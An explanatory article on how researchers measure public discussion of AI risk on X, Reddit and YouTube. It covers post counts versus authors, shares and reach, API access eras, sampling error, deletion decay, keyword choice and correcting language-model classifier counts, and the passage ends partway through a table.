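# Measuring AI risk discussion on X, Reddit, YouTube and online forums as data access shrinks

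## What post counts measure and how researchers obtained them

Researchers, campaigners and journalists often gauge attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by counting posts, comments, views and likes on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, YouTube and specialist forums. They often treat a rising count as a sign of rising public concern. An *AI-risk post* is a post, comment or video that discusses any kind of harm from AI, from job loss to human extinction. A *catastrophic-risk post* is an AI-risk post about extinction, loss of control over AI or harm on a comparable scale. A post that mocks the idea of extinction also counts because it discusses the idea, so the counts measure how much attention the risks get rather than how many people agree that they are real.

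People usually consult post counts to learn whether discussion of AI risk has grown over the past year. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described American worries about the technology boiling over in offices and at dinner tables. Much of the appeal of posts is that they leave a public record, unlike dinner-table conversations. But the question of whether discussion has grown has at least four answers, depending on whether one counts posts, counts distinct authors, calculates the share of all posts that concern AI risk, or measures reach. Two common measures of reach are views and engagement. A *view* is one display of a post or video, as the platform defines it, so one person can produce several. *Engagement* means recorded reactions such as likes, replies, reposts, votes and comments.

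The figures in this table are invented. They describe one imaginary platform in the same month of two successive years.

| Quantity (invented figures) | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk posts | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
| Distinct authors of those posts | 6,000 | 4,500 | −25% |
| All posts on the platform | 20 million | 30 million | +50% |
| AI-risk posts as a share of all posts | 0.05% | 0.04% | −20% |
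| Views of AI-risk posts | 5 million | 8 million | +60% |
| Likes and replies to AI-risk posts | 150,000 | 120,000 | −20% |

From the same table, a campaigner could correctly report that discussion grew by a fifth and a sceptic that it shrank by a fifth. On this imaginary platform, fewer people post about AI risk but they post more often, the platform grows faster than discussion of the subject, and AI-risk posts are shown to more people, who react to them less. Tracking all of these changes requires a separate *series* for each quantity, meaning measurements taken by the same rule at regular intervals.

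### Posts, authors, shares and reach

Even a simple count of posts depends on whether it includes reposts. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) collected nearly every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million. Retweets, which pass on someone else's post, made up 50.7 percent, replies 24.2 percent and original posts only 20.8 percent. Excluding retweets would have roughly halved the total. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) excluded both retweets and posts not in English, so its totals cannot be compared directly with those of a study that counted retweets.

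On the same day, about 40.2 million accounts posted, but about 175,000 of them (0.44 percent) wrote half of all the tweets, each posting at least 39 times. When so few accounts write so much, a post count can jump because a small number of enthusiasts had a busy month, so authors need to be counted separately. Counting accounts helps but doesn't give the number of people. *On two existing approaches to statistical analysis of social media data* (2019) distinguishes posts, accounts and users, and points out that one user can hold several accounts with no public link between them.

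Posting is less concentrated among heavy users in some online communities. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025 in a subreddit (a Reddit community with its own subject and moderators) devoted to OpenAI's chatbot. The median user posted once, only 32 users posted more than 50 times, and newcomers wrote around half of each day's posts. Part of the contrast with Twitter arises because Dai and colleagues counted only posts that open a discussion, without the comments beneath them, whereas the Twitter figures include every reply and retweet.

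Dividing a count by a *denominator*, the total number of posts on the platform or in the community over the same period, gives a share that accounts for growth. In Pew Research Center surveys, the percentage of US adults who reported using Reddit rose from 18 in 2021 to 25 in 2026, while the percentage for X fell from 23 to 18. Pew changed the ways people could respond in 2023 and 2024, so some of the difference may come from the method. With more people on Reddit, the number of AI-risk posts there could rise even if no one became more interested in the subject. The number of members is a poor substitute for the number of posts, though. Dai and colleagues found that posts on r/ChatGPT did not increase with subscribers.

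Shares can also mislead, because they change when the number of other posts changes. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 posts are about AI risk, and then 1,000 newcomers each post one picture made with an image generator. The AI-risk share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, even though people are still discussing AI risk as much as before. Dai and colleagues, who track shares rather than counts, name this as a possible failure of their method and check total post volume for signs of it. For the same reason, the choice of denominator matters. AI-risk posts can rise as a share of all posts on a platform while falling as a share of posts about AI, if posts about AI products grow even faster.

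Reach does not track the number of posts or authors. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) examined 15,767 tweets from eight days in March 2026 and found that 81 accounts, the top 1 percent of 8,148, drew 61.5 percent of all engagement. The study covers a short period and a subject far from AI, but its finding fits older evidence that posting often does not bring an audience. For Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, researchers followed the public accounts of 917 survey respondents in the summer of 2021. A highly active user's posts from a typical month drew an average of 37 likes and one retweet in total. A sharp rise in views may therefore result from a few prominent accounts taking up the subject.

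### Streams, samples and archive searches

To count millions of posts, researchers use an application programming interface, or *API*, which lets outside software request a platform's data. A researcher's program requests, for instance, all posts that contain a certain phrase, and the platform returns each post's text, time, account number, and number of likes and reposts. Twitter's API offered several types of request, each better suited to some of the four quantities than to others.

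The full stream, which Twitter called the Firehose, delivers every public post as users publish it. It provides posts, authors and the totals needed to calculate shares, but it was expensive and required a lot of storage. It also includes only posts published after the researcher connects, so it can't provide counts for earlier periods.

A filtered stream delivers only posts that match chosen keywords. Twitter capped its free version at 1 percent of all posts on the platform at any moment, and delivered only some of the matching posts when they exceeded that limit. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared the free stream with the Firehose over four weeks, using the same search terms about Syria. The free stream returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344. Daily coverage averaged 43.5 percent and fell when the subject surged, so the free stream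 flattened the peaks that matter most in a study of attention. The cap probably mattered less for AI risk, because 1 percent of 375 million tweets a day is 3.75 million, far more than a narrow subject is likely to attract outside a few moments of intense news.

A random sample contains a fixed fraction of all posts, whatever their subject. X still describes two such streams, a 1 percent stream and a 10 percent stream nicknamed the Decahose. *When is it Biased?* (2014) compared hashtag popularity in the 1 percent stream and the Firehose, and found that the 1 percent stream behaved like a true random sample. It is therefore a sound basis for estimating the share of posts about a subject, since that share should be about the same in the sample as on the whole platform.

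A 1 percent sample is less reliable for rare subjects. If 2,000 posts a day discussed catastrophic risk (an invented figure), the sample would catch about 20 of them. Chance alone would move that number by four or five in either direction (the square root of 20 is about 4.5), so a real increase of 20 percent would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Over a 30-day month, the sample would hold about 600 posts and the chance error would shrink to about 4 percent, which is small enough to work with. Authors are harder to count because frequent posters are more likely to appear in the sample. A person who posts once has a 1 percent chance of appearing, while a person who posts 39 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32 percent. Multiplying the number of sampled authors by 100 would therefore give a badly wrong total.

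An archive search returns old posts that match a query. Twitter opened its full archive, reaching back to 2006, to approved academics, who could then decide in 2022, for example, to study tweets from 2019. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, tested the service and found that it returned nearly everything still on the platform, up to 10 million tweets a month.

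The catch lies in the words "still on the platform". Users delete posts, make accounts private or lose them to suspension. The same tests found 6.1 percent of tweets gone within a day and 15.6 percent within a month. About half of a set of tweets from 2011 to 2014 had vanished by 2022. For tweets at least a month old, the authors fitted this curve to the proportion still available after *d* days:

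f(*d*) = 0.40 · e^(−0.0017*d*) + 0.46

Under the formula, 84 percent of posts are still available after one month and about 66 percent after thirteen months. If people had posted the same amount about AI risk in both months, an archive search would show a rise of roughly 26 percent. Deletion distorts AI risk's share of all posts less, because it reduces the total too, and it doesn't distort the share at all if AI-risk posts disappear at the same rate as other posts. Researchers can also avoid most of the distortion by collecting each month's posts at the same age.

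Even with the archive open, a denominator was hard to obtain because the search tool required a search term, so researchers couldn't simply request every tweet. To collect their complete day of tweets, Pfeffer's team searched for all tweets, in any language Twitter recognised, that did *not* contain a certain long random string. They split the day into 86,400 one-second requests and divided these among 80 sets of access credentials.

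### Access before 2023

*Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides the history of access into four overlapping eras. In the "pre-API age", before about 2010, researchers had few ways to collect platform data with software. In the "voluntary-API age" that followed, platforms chose to open their data. Anyone could use Twitter's standard API for free, verified academics got the larger allowance described above, and companies that could afford the Firehose could buy it. Reddit's API was also free. For Facebook and Instagram, researchers had CrowdTangle, a tool from their owner, Meta, that covered only the larger public pages and groups.

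The "post-API age" began in 2018, when Facebook restricted its API after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited users' personal data. Twitter and Reddit, the platforms most used for studying AI discussion, ended free access to their APIs in 2023. Mimizuka and colleagues call the present era the "post-post-API age" because the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data.

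While platforms provided data voluntarily, a company could change the terms or close the service whenever it liked. Platforms built most APIs for businesses, and researchers benefited by accident, though Mimizuka and colleagues single out Twitter's academic programme as an exception. While that programme lasted, it allowed work that is now hard to repeat. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, for example, drew on tweets from January 2019 to late March 2023, starting nearly four years before the launch of ChatGPT.

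### Posts compared with polls

A post count covers only people who chose to post, counts them once for every post, and leaves out everyone who stayed silent. It also doesn't record their answers to a common question. An opinion poll draws on a list or method that gives people across the population a chance of selection. The pollster asks everyone chosen the same question, counts each person once (with weights to correct known imbalances) and records those who have no opinion. As *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011) pointed out, even a complete collection of tweets is an uneven selection of remarks by an unrepresentative group of people.

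X and Reddit users are not representative of US adults. In Pew's 2026 survey, 31 percent of US adults under 30 used X, compared with 7 percent of those 65 or over. Among college graduates, 36 percent used Reddit, compared with 12 percent of people with a high school education or less. The people who post are an even narrower group. In Pew's 2021 study, the most active quarter of US adult Twitter users produced 97 percent of the tweets, and the median user among the rest posted zero tweets a month.

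People's opinions also affect whether they post. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) compared the news links shared on the subreddit r/politics with the self-reported politics of its active members. Liberal-leaning sources supplied 74.4 percent of the links, while 58.6 percent of the members called themselves liberal. In a survey with 439 responses across twelve political subreddits, people who believed they held a minority view stayed silent 72.1 percent of the time. If the same holds for AI, the posts on a forum may underrepresent whichever view its members believe is in the minority, whether that is worry about extinction or doubt about it.

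Reading a person's opinion from their posts is unreliable, even when researchers know who the person is. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared tweets and survey answers from the same 1,129 people. From the tweets, the researchers correctly identified most people who took a side in the survey, but on some subjects they also assigned a position to many people whose survey answers did not match it. The mismatches arose because people changed their minds between tweet and survey, the tweets and the survey measured slightly different things, and both respondents and annotators made mistakes.

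Post counts also depend on what people think is worth posting. On r/ChatGPT, posts about programming became less common over three years in which use of ChatGPT kept growing. Dai and colleagues suggest that using it for programming had become routine, though some of the discussion may have moved to specialised subreddits. Posts expressing worry about AI could become less common for the same reason. A person who posted in alarm in 2023 may be just as alarmed in 2026 but post less because they see nothing new to add.

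A biased series can still be useful, because a constant bias distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts any single figure. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) found that Twitter users who expressed a view on the Clinton–Trump election leaned too far towards the Democrats. Yet for more than five months, changes in opinion on Twitter matched those in the national polling average and came about ten days earlier. The method relied on hashtags that sorted users into two clear camps, and on a mix of users that stayed fairly stable over those months. A comparison of AI-risk posts across a year or more has to remain valid even as users join, leave and change their habits.

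## Deciding which posts are about AI risk

Counting AI-risk posts requires a rule for recognising them. Researchers usually write a list of search terms, collect the posts that match, discard those on other subjects and label a sample of the rest by hand. They then train or instruct a classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) to label the remainder, measure its error rate and correct the count. Each stage misses some relevant posts or includes some irrelevant ones. If the error rate changes over time, the counts will show a false trend.

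In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) classified a small set of tweets by hand. They were surveying AI researchers about three social harms and wanted to check that the public worried about them too. They collected 300 tweets containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" over three weeks in April and May 2019. One author labelled the tweets and a second checked a random sample of the labels. Only 172 of the tweets were about artificial intelligence. Some of the others were about the basketball player Allen Iverson, whose initials are AI. Of the 172, eight concerned existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), seven oppression and discrimination, and six economic inequality.

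Existential risk therefore made up 4.7 percent of the tweets about AI. With only eight cases, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true shares reasonably compatible with the sample) runs from roughly 2 to 9 percent. Even if a second sample of 172 a year later had contained 16 such tweets, chance could have explained the difference. Reducing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 1,700 tweets about AI, or about 3,000 collected tweets if the same proportion were irrelevant. The interval accounts only for chance, not for labelling mistakes or tweets about AI that use neither search term.

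### Choosing search terms

*Precision* is the share of posts selected by a search or classifier that are on the subject. *Recall* is the share of all posts on the subject that the search or classifier finds. The 2019 search had a precision of 57 percent for tweets about AI, but under 3 percent for tweets about existential risk. Nobody knows its recall, because measuring it would require reading tweets that didn't match, such as those that mention "killer robots" but never say "AI". Adding search terms usually raises recall and lowers precision.

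King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, show that people are very bad at thinking of the right search terms. They suggest that researchers think the task is easy because they search Google every day, and propose using a computer to help find the terms.

Researchers can also choose search terms carefully by hand. For *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026), researchers read the top 100 tweets returned for "cyber security" and the top 100 for "digital privacy", and drew up 168 candidate terms. They searched for each candidate, looked at the top 20 results and kept 81 terms. They dropped "passwords" because it turned up too often in irrelevant tweets, though the other terms still brought in many tweets that mentioned passwords. Anyone writing a list for AI risk has to decide in the same way whether to include "alignment", which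 can mean making AI pursue the goals its designers intend or adjusting a car's wheels.

Software can find candidate search terms in several ways. The simplest is to compare posts known to be on the subject with other posts and list the words that are much more common in the first group. *Dynamic Social Media Monitoring for Fast-Evolving Online Discussions* (2021) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Given "#insurrection", the software produced the 30 nearest terms, ranked by closeness and frequency. It also forecast which hashtags would become more common, and the researchers decided which to add. *The Keyword Explorer Suite* (2023) used language models to suggest terms because their training text covers communities whose vocabulary a researcher may not know. *Finding Social Media Trolls* (2019) argues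 that choosing terms by hand is too slow for a fast-moving debate and favours updating the list automatically.

Automatically updating the list of search terms helps find as many posts as possible this week, but it makes months harder to compare because the rule for selecting posts changes with the list. A jump in March may only reflect a popular hashtag that the software added that month. Running each new version of the list over all the earlier months fixes this, but it requires access to an archive.

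Even the same search terms can give different totals in different tools. *Exploring the effect of streamed social media data variations* (2021) compared two tools for collecting tweets, Twarc and RAPID, and found that RAPID missed between 26 and 42 percent of the tweets Twarc collected. RAPID's developers explained that it discards a tweet if the terms don't appear in the tweet's text or the author's name or profile.

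### Changing vocabulary, irony and images

People who discuss catastrophic risk have their own slang. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. A "doomer" is someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, and people who disagree often use the word as an insult. People also use it for climate pessimists, so it is a poor search term on its own. "Superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans, is more formal and has spread well beyond specialists.

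*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used one fixed list of terms to gather 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, dated January 2018 to April 2023. The list includes "bot", "big data" and "artificial general intelligence", but not "ChatGPT" or any of those four terms. These omissions matter little for mapping the many ways people talk about AI, which was the paper's purpose, but they would matter a great deal for a count of AI-risk posts. If someone wrote "this chatbot frightens me" in 2021 and "ChatGPT frightens me" in 2023, only the first post would match the list. Anthis and colleagues also removed punctuation and emojis before their analysis, which is common practice but alters "p(doom)" and deletes the emoji that marks a post as a joke.

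A fixed keyword list can create a false trend. Suppose people publish 1,000 catastrophic-risk posts in each of two years. A list written in the first year matches 600 of that year's posts but only 400 of the next year's, because some people have switched to newer words. The count falls by a third even though the amount of discussion stays the same. A list written in the second year matches 400 of the older posts and 600 of the newer ones, so the count rises by half. A fixed list can also hide a real trend. If discussion had grown to 1,500 posts in the second year and the first list still matched 40 percent of them, the count would be 600 in both years.

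Words can also pick up new uses. If companies start to advertise their products as "superintelligence", the number of matches will rise even if nobody is discussing harm.

Posts that mock AI risk still count as posts about it, which makes irony less of a problem. But some jokes use the language of AI risk without really being about it, such as "My toaster has achieved superintelligence, we're doomed." Whoever labels the posts has to decide how to treat such jokes and write the decision down so that other labelers treat them the same way.

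A keyword search can't find a meme whose only words are inside the picture, and transcripts miss videos without speech. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of discussion of language models in health, transcribed YouTube and TikTok videos and had to leave out 693 that had only music or no audio. Some newer models can read images directly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels pictures and video frames along with their text. Without such a tool, a series will understate growth if more of the discussion moves into memes and clips without speech.

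### Filtering and labelling

Keyword searches usually bring in many irrelevant posts. Zhou and colleagues collected 62,783 items that contained at least one health term and one term for a language model. They searched for "google gemini" instead of "gemini" to keep out astronomy, but a post about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays could still match, since "abuse" can be a health term. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove such items, which left 21,773. The filter kept 73 percent of research press releases but only 31 percent of Reddit posts. Reddit had about six times as many items as YouTube before filtering and 3.4 times as many afterwards. Comparing raw keyword counts between platforms can therefore be badly misleading.

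Labels also depend on the definition used. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, hand-labelled 434 posts while refining their instructions to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They then ran the model on 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as describing harm from AI. Their definition of harm includes outages, paywalls and minor annoyances, and 45 percent of the flagged posts fell into a category for user frustration. But they counted a post about hypothetical harm only if it clearly expressed something like anxiety or dread. A complaint about a crashing chatbot could therefore count, while a calm argument that AI may cause human extinction did not. None of their 12 main categories is devoted to catastrophic risk, so their data can't show how many posts were about it.

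The way Rowe and colleagues chose communities could also create a rise in harm posts. They picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportions of harm posts in May and June 2026, then counted harm posts in those subreddits back to January 2025. Communities that happened to be alarmed in mid-2026, or that barely existed in early 2025, were more likely to be included. Some of the increase they report in monthly harm posts over the 18 months may come from this selection, just as a word list written at the end of a period matches more posts from the end.

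### Measuring a classifier's errors

To test the model, two of the researchers checked 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. They agreed on 90 percent of the posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After resolving their disagreements, they found a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97, which corresponds to 35 correct posts among the 50 flagged and one missed post among the 50 unflagged.

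The precision applies to the whole collection, but the recall doesn't, because unflagged posts made up half of the test set and 90 percent of the full 5.7 million. One miss in 50 unflagged test posts implies about 104,000 misses among the roughly 5.2 million unflagged posts in the collection. About 402,000 of the flagged posts would be correct, so recall over the whole collection would be 402,000 out of 506,000, or about 0.80. That estimate rests on a single missed post. The 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.4 to 10.5 percent, so recall could be anywhere from about 0.4 to above 0.95.

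The two researchers were also judging whether the model's label was right, and it is easier to agree with a label than to contradict it. Labelling the posts without seeing the model's answer would be a stricter test. Neither test can detect posts that were excluded earlier. Rowe and colleagues left out all comments and all posts under 50 words, so a one-line joke about p(doom) could not be included.

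### Correcting the count

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can estimate the true share of AI-risk posts from the share it flags. They need recall and one more quantity, *specificity*, which is the share of irrelevant posts that the classifier correctly leaves out. The flagged posts consist of the relevant ones it finds and the irrelevant ones it lets in:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

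Rearranging gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 3 percent of posts and has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3 percent. For 100,000 posts, the numbers work out like this:

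| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI risk | 1,026 | 256 | 1,282 |
| About something else | 1,974 | 96,744 | 98,718 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flagged posts are false positives. The classifier wrongly flags only 2 percent of irrelevant posts, but there are so many irrelevant posts that these errors outnumber the posts that are about AI risk. The false positives also make relative changes over time look smaller. If the true share of AI risk posts doubled to 2.6 percent, the flagged share would rise by only a third, from 3 to 4 percent.

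The correction is very sensitive to specificity. In the example, the corrected share is zero if specificity is 0.97 and 2.5 percent if it is 0.99. A hand-labelled sample of 100 irrelevant posts is too small to distinguish between these values. A sample of about 3,000 would estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, but the corrected share could still be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.9 percent. Lee and colleagues point out that once the collection is very large, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the hand-labelled sample, so collecting more posts doesn't help.

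With rarer subjects, the correction can fail altogether. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one post in a thousand is relevant and the classifier wrongly flags one irrelevant post in a thousand, about half of the posts it flags are irrelevant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar, with a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Whenever the observed share of similar pairs fell below 3.2 percent, the formula gave a negative number and the researchers recorded zero. A monthly series on catastrophic risk that followed this rule could show zero in every quiet month, and discussion would then seem to start suddenly.

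Narrowing the collection first works better. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports that mention pregnancy, applied the correction only to reports found by an initial search, where relevant cases were far more common. Posts about catastrophic risk are a tiny share of all posts but a few percent of posts about AI, so the same approach suits them. The corrected figure then covers only posts that matched the search terms, so the search's recall needs a separate estimate.

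The correction assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the labelled sample as in the rest of the posts. It still works if AI risk becomes more common, but not if people start using words that the classifier handles badly. Error rates measured on posts from 2023 may be wrong for posts from 2026, so a long series needs new hand labels in every period. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the correction's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is small.

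### Language models as classifiers

The older way to build a classifier is to train it on thousands of hand-labelled posts. Zhou and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, training the language model RoBERTa on 4,500 labelled items to recognise how a text frames an issue. For other tasks, they gave GPT-4o-mini written instructions and four examples. Prompting a model takes much less work than training one, and it has become cheap. Rowe and colleagues paid about $2,600 to classify their 5.7 million posts.

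How well a language model's labels match people's depends on the question. In a test of 100 items, GPT-4o-mini agreed well with human labels on whether an item was about using language models in health, with a kappa of 0.79. It did less well at identifying which kinds of risk an item mentioned, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.79. Human coders also found finer categories harder. In Rowe and colleagues' study, two coders agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a post described harm, but 71.7 percent of the time on the type of harm. A count of AI posts is therefore likely to be more reliable than a count of AI-risk posts, and both are likely to be more reliable than a breakdown by type of risk.

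Good agreement on individual posts doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right on economics than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels. Even the best models they tested led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for classifying ideology and framing. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate for current models is probably lower.

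The finding about deliberate manipulation is harder to dismiss. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. A campaigner who wanted to show AI-risk posts rising, or a sceptic who wanted to show them falling, could try several prompts and publish the most convenient result. Announcing the model and prompt in advance guards against this, as does a modest amount of human labelling. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

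### Replacing the model

A series that runs for several years will probably outlast the model that labels its posts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may retire or update models without notice, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model version and prompt.

The jump can be large. Dobi and colleagues tested several models on the same posts and compared each with a single human reviewer. In one policy area, the recall of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 percentage points below the reviewer's, while that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points above. Switching from Claude to Gemini would raise recall by 18 points, but Gemini would also wrongly flag an extra 6 percent of irrelevant posts. Even a tenth of that increase in false positives would lift an observed share of 3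 percent to about 3.6 percent, an apparent rise of a fifth even if what people posted had not changed. Changing the instructions also matters, as GPT-5.4's recall was 10 points higher in a setup that gave it the complete policy document than in one with more reasoning effort.

*OLAF* (2025), a set of guidelines for software engineering research, recommends keeping 50 to 100 items labelled by at least two experts and rerunning the classifier on them whenever the model, prompt or settings change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing a test set at the start of a study and logging agreement with human labels after each update. A set of 50 to 100 items will reveal a serious failure but not a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97, which would add about one error per 100 irrelevant posts. A frozen set also goes out of date, so a new model could score perfectly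 on posts from 2023 and still misread slang from 2026.

Dobi and colleagues use a fixed model version where they can and relabel older posts when their definitions change. Relabelling is also the safest response to a new model, because the same classifier then covers every month. Rowe and colleagues labelled all 18 months with a single version of Gemini, so their series has no jump caused by a change of model. Anyone extending it into 2027 would need either that version or the original posts from January 2025 onwards, to relabel them with a new model. However, the dataset they are releasing contains only summaries.

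## Post counts on Twitter before free access ended

Published studies of tweets about AI cover posts from as early as 2007, the year after Twitter launched. Researchers asked different questions and used different search rules, so their results form several short series instead of one long one.

### The rise of late 2014

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) covers the longest period, using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. The association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014 and mostly concerned existential risk. Neri and Cozman attribute this to experts who took public positions, and conclude that experts, rather than actual disasters, had so far driven the perception of AI risk.

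The study is based on a 1988 theory, the social amplification of risk, which holds that public alarm depends on both the damage a hazard does and how people and institutions pass on news of it. Journalists, scientists and ordinary people repeat and reinterpret warnings, making them sound more or less serious. Their reactions can have further effects, such as calls for regulation or, in the case of AI, the founding of new companies and institutes. A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone can therefore cause widespread alarm if prominent people warn about it.

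The rise fits the timing of the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind, which the BBC reported on 2 December 2014, and no AI disaster that autumn offers another explanation. But the Huffington Post had already reported in May that Hawking was terrified of AI, about half a year before the rise, so something else had probably changed by December. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence* that summer, other famous people had begun to speak up, and newspapers may have given the later warning more space.

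Separating these explanations would require daily counts and a record of who repeated whose statements. Neri and Cozman acknowledge in a note that reconstructing the spread would take a network analysis, which they leave to further research. Their data therefore show when the rise happened and what it was about, but the claim that experts caused it remains a plausible guess.

The comparison with accidents is weaker still, because before 2018 there were many warnings to study but hardly any disasters that everyone blamed on AI. The paper cites reports on two serious failures of automated trading, the "flash crash" of May 2010 and the one at the firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Few people would have called those trading programs AI, so the absence of a surge in tweets about AI risk afterward is little evidence of how people would react to a disaster they all blamed on AI.

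*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced the public warnings about AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018 to prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs. They were undeniably experts in their own fields, but Galanos considered their knowledge of AI questionable, so "experts" is a generous word for them here. If they did cause the rise, fame may have mattered more than expertise.

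### Ordinary and expert tweeters in 2017

In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared experts with other people who tweeted about AI. To find ordinary users, they searched for #ai, #artificialintelligence, #machinelearning and #bigdata, and collected 2.3 million tweets. Many carried several of these hashtags, and removing duplicates left about 200,000 tweets from 33,000 users, all from February 2017. The experts were 30 "AI influencers" from an IBM list, including Elon Musk, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

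Both groups used more positive than negative language, but the experts were 38 percent more negative. That figure is hard to interpret because Manikonda and colleagues took the experts' tweets from their timelines instead of searching for AI hashtags, so they compared tweets about AI with 30 experts' tweets on any subject. Their software detected emotional words regardless of topic, so an expert's complaint about a delayed flight could count as negative. A larger follow-up, *Tweeting AI: Perceptions of Lay versus Expert Twitterati* (2018), also found the lay public more positive about AI than experts. Neither result shows what share of tweets were about catastrophic risk, and a single month of data can't show a trend.

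Retweets are more direct evidence of whether experts drive attention. Other users retweeted 63 percent of the ordinary users' tweets at least once, but only 35 percent of the experts'. Manikonda and colleagues concluded that the experts' tweets spread less. Yet the experts' tweets averaged about 40 retweets and the ordinary users' about 19, because a few expert tweets were retweeted very heavily. The most retweeted expert tweet had 31,297 retweets, compared with 3,364 for the most retweeted ordinary tweet. These figures are compatible with Neri and Cozman's account as long as a handful of expert statements drew nearly all the attention.

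### What the Academic API could find

Twitter's Academic API let approved researchers search the tweet archive with queries that combined, for example, a phrase, a language and a date range. By default it returned only each tweet's text and ID number, and researchers had to request other data, such as the time or the number of likes. Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023), from the University of Warwick, describes using the API to collect matching tweets and the conversations they belonged to.

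In their 2022 audit, Pfeffer and colleagues posted 3,400 tweets containing a random 42-character string, and the API search found every one. They also searched for tweets about 20 bursts of online outrage from 2011 to 2014. They had 165,267 of these tweets from a 10 percent sample collected live, which implied a total of about 1.65 million, but their archive search in March 2022 returned only 799,033.

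Search errors accounted for few of the missing tweets. Of the 90,908 sampled tweets missing from the results, 72.9 percent no longer existed and 26.6 percent belonged to users who had made their tweets private. Only 421, or 0.5 percent, were still public and should have appeared.

Losing one account can also remove many other people's tweets. When Twitter suspended Donald Trump, his tweets and every retweet of them disappeared from the archive. If a few prominent accounts are responsible for most of a spike in AI-risk tweets, much of the spike can disappear if Twitter later suspends one of them or its owner leaves.

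Archive searches also returned authors' current profiles, even for old tweets. Someone who became an AI researcher in 2021 would appear as one next to their tweets from 2015, so any study that uses profiles to identify experts could count people as experts before they were.

### Why older months look quieter

Over several years, deletion alone can produce a large false rise in an archive search. Suppose people posted exactly 100,000 AI-risk tweets every year, and a researcher collected them all on 1 January 2023. The decay curve from the 2022 audit, applied to tweets from the middle of each year, gives these totals:

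| Year of posting | Tweets posted (invented) | Tweets found in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100,000 | 47,000 |
| 2018 | 100,000 | 48,000 |
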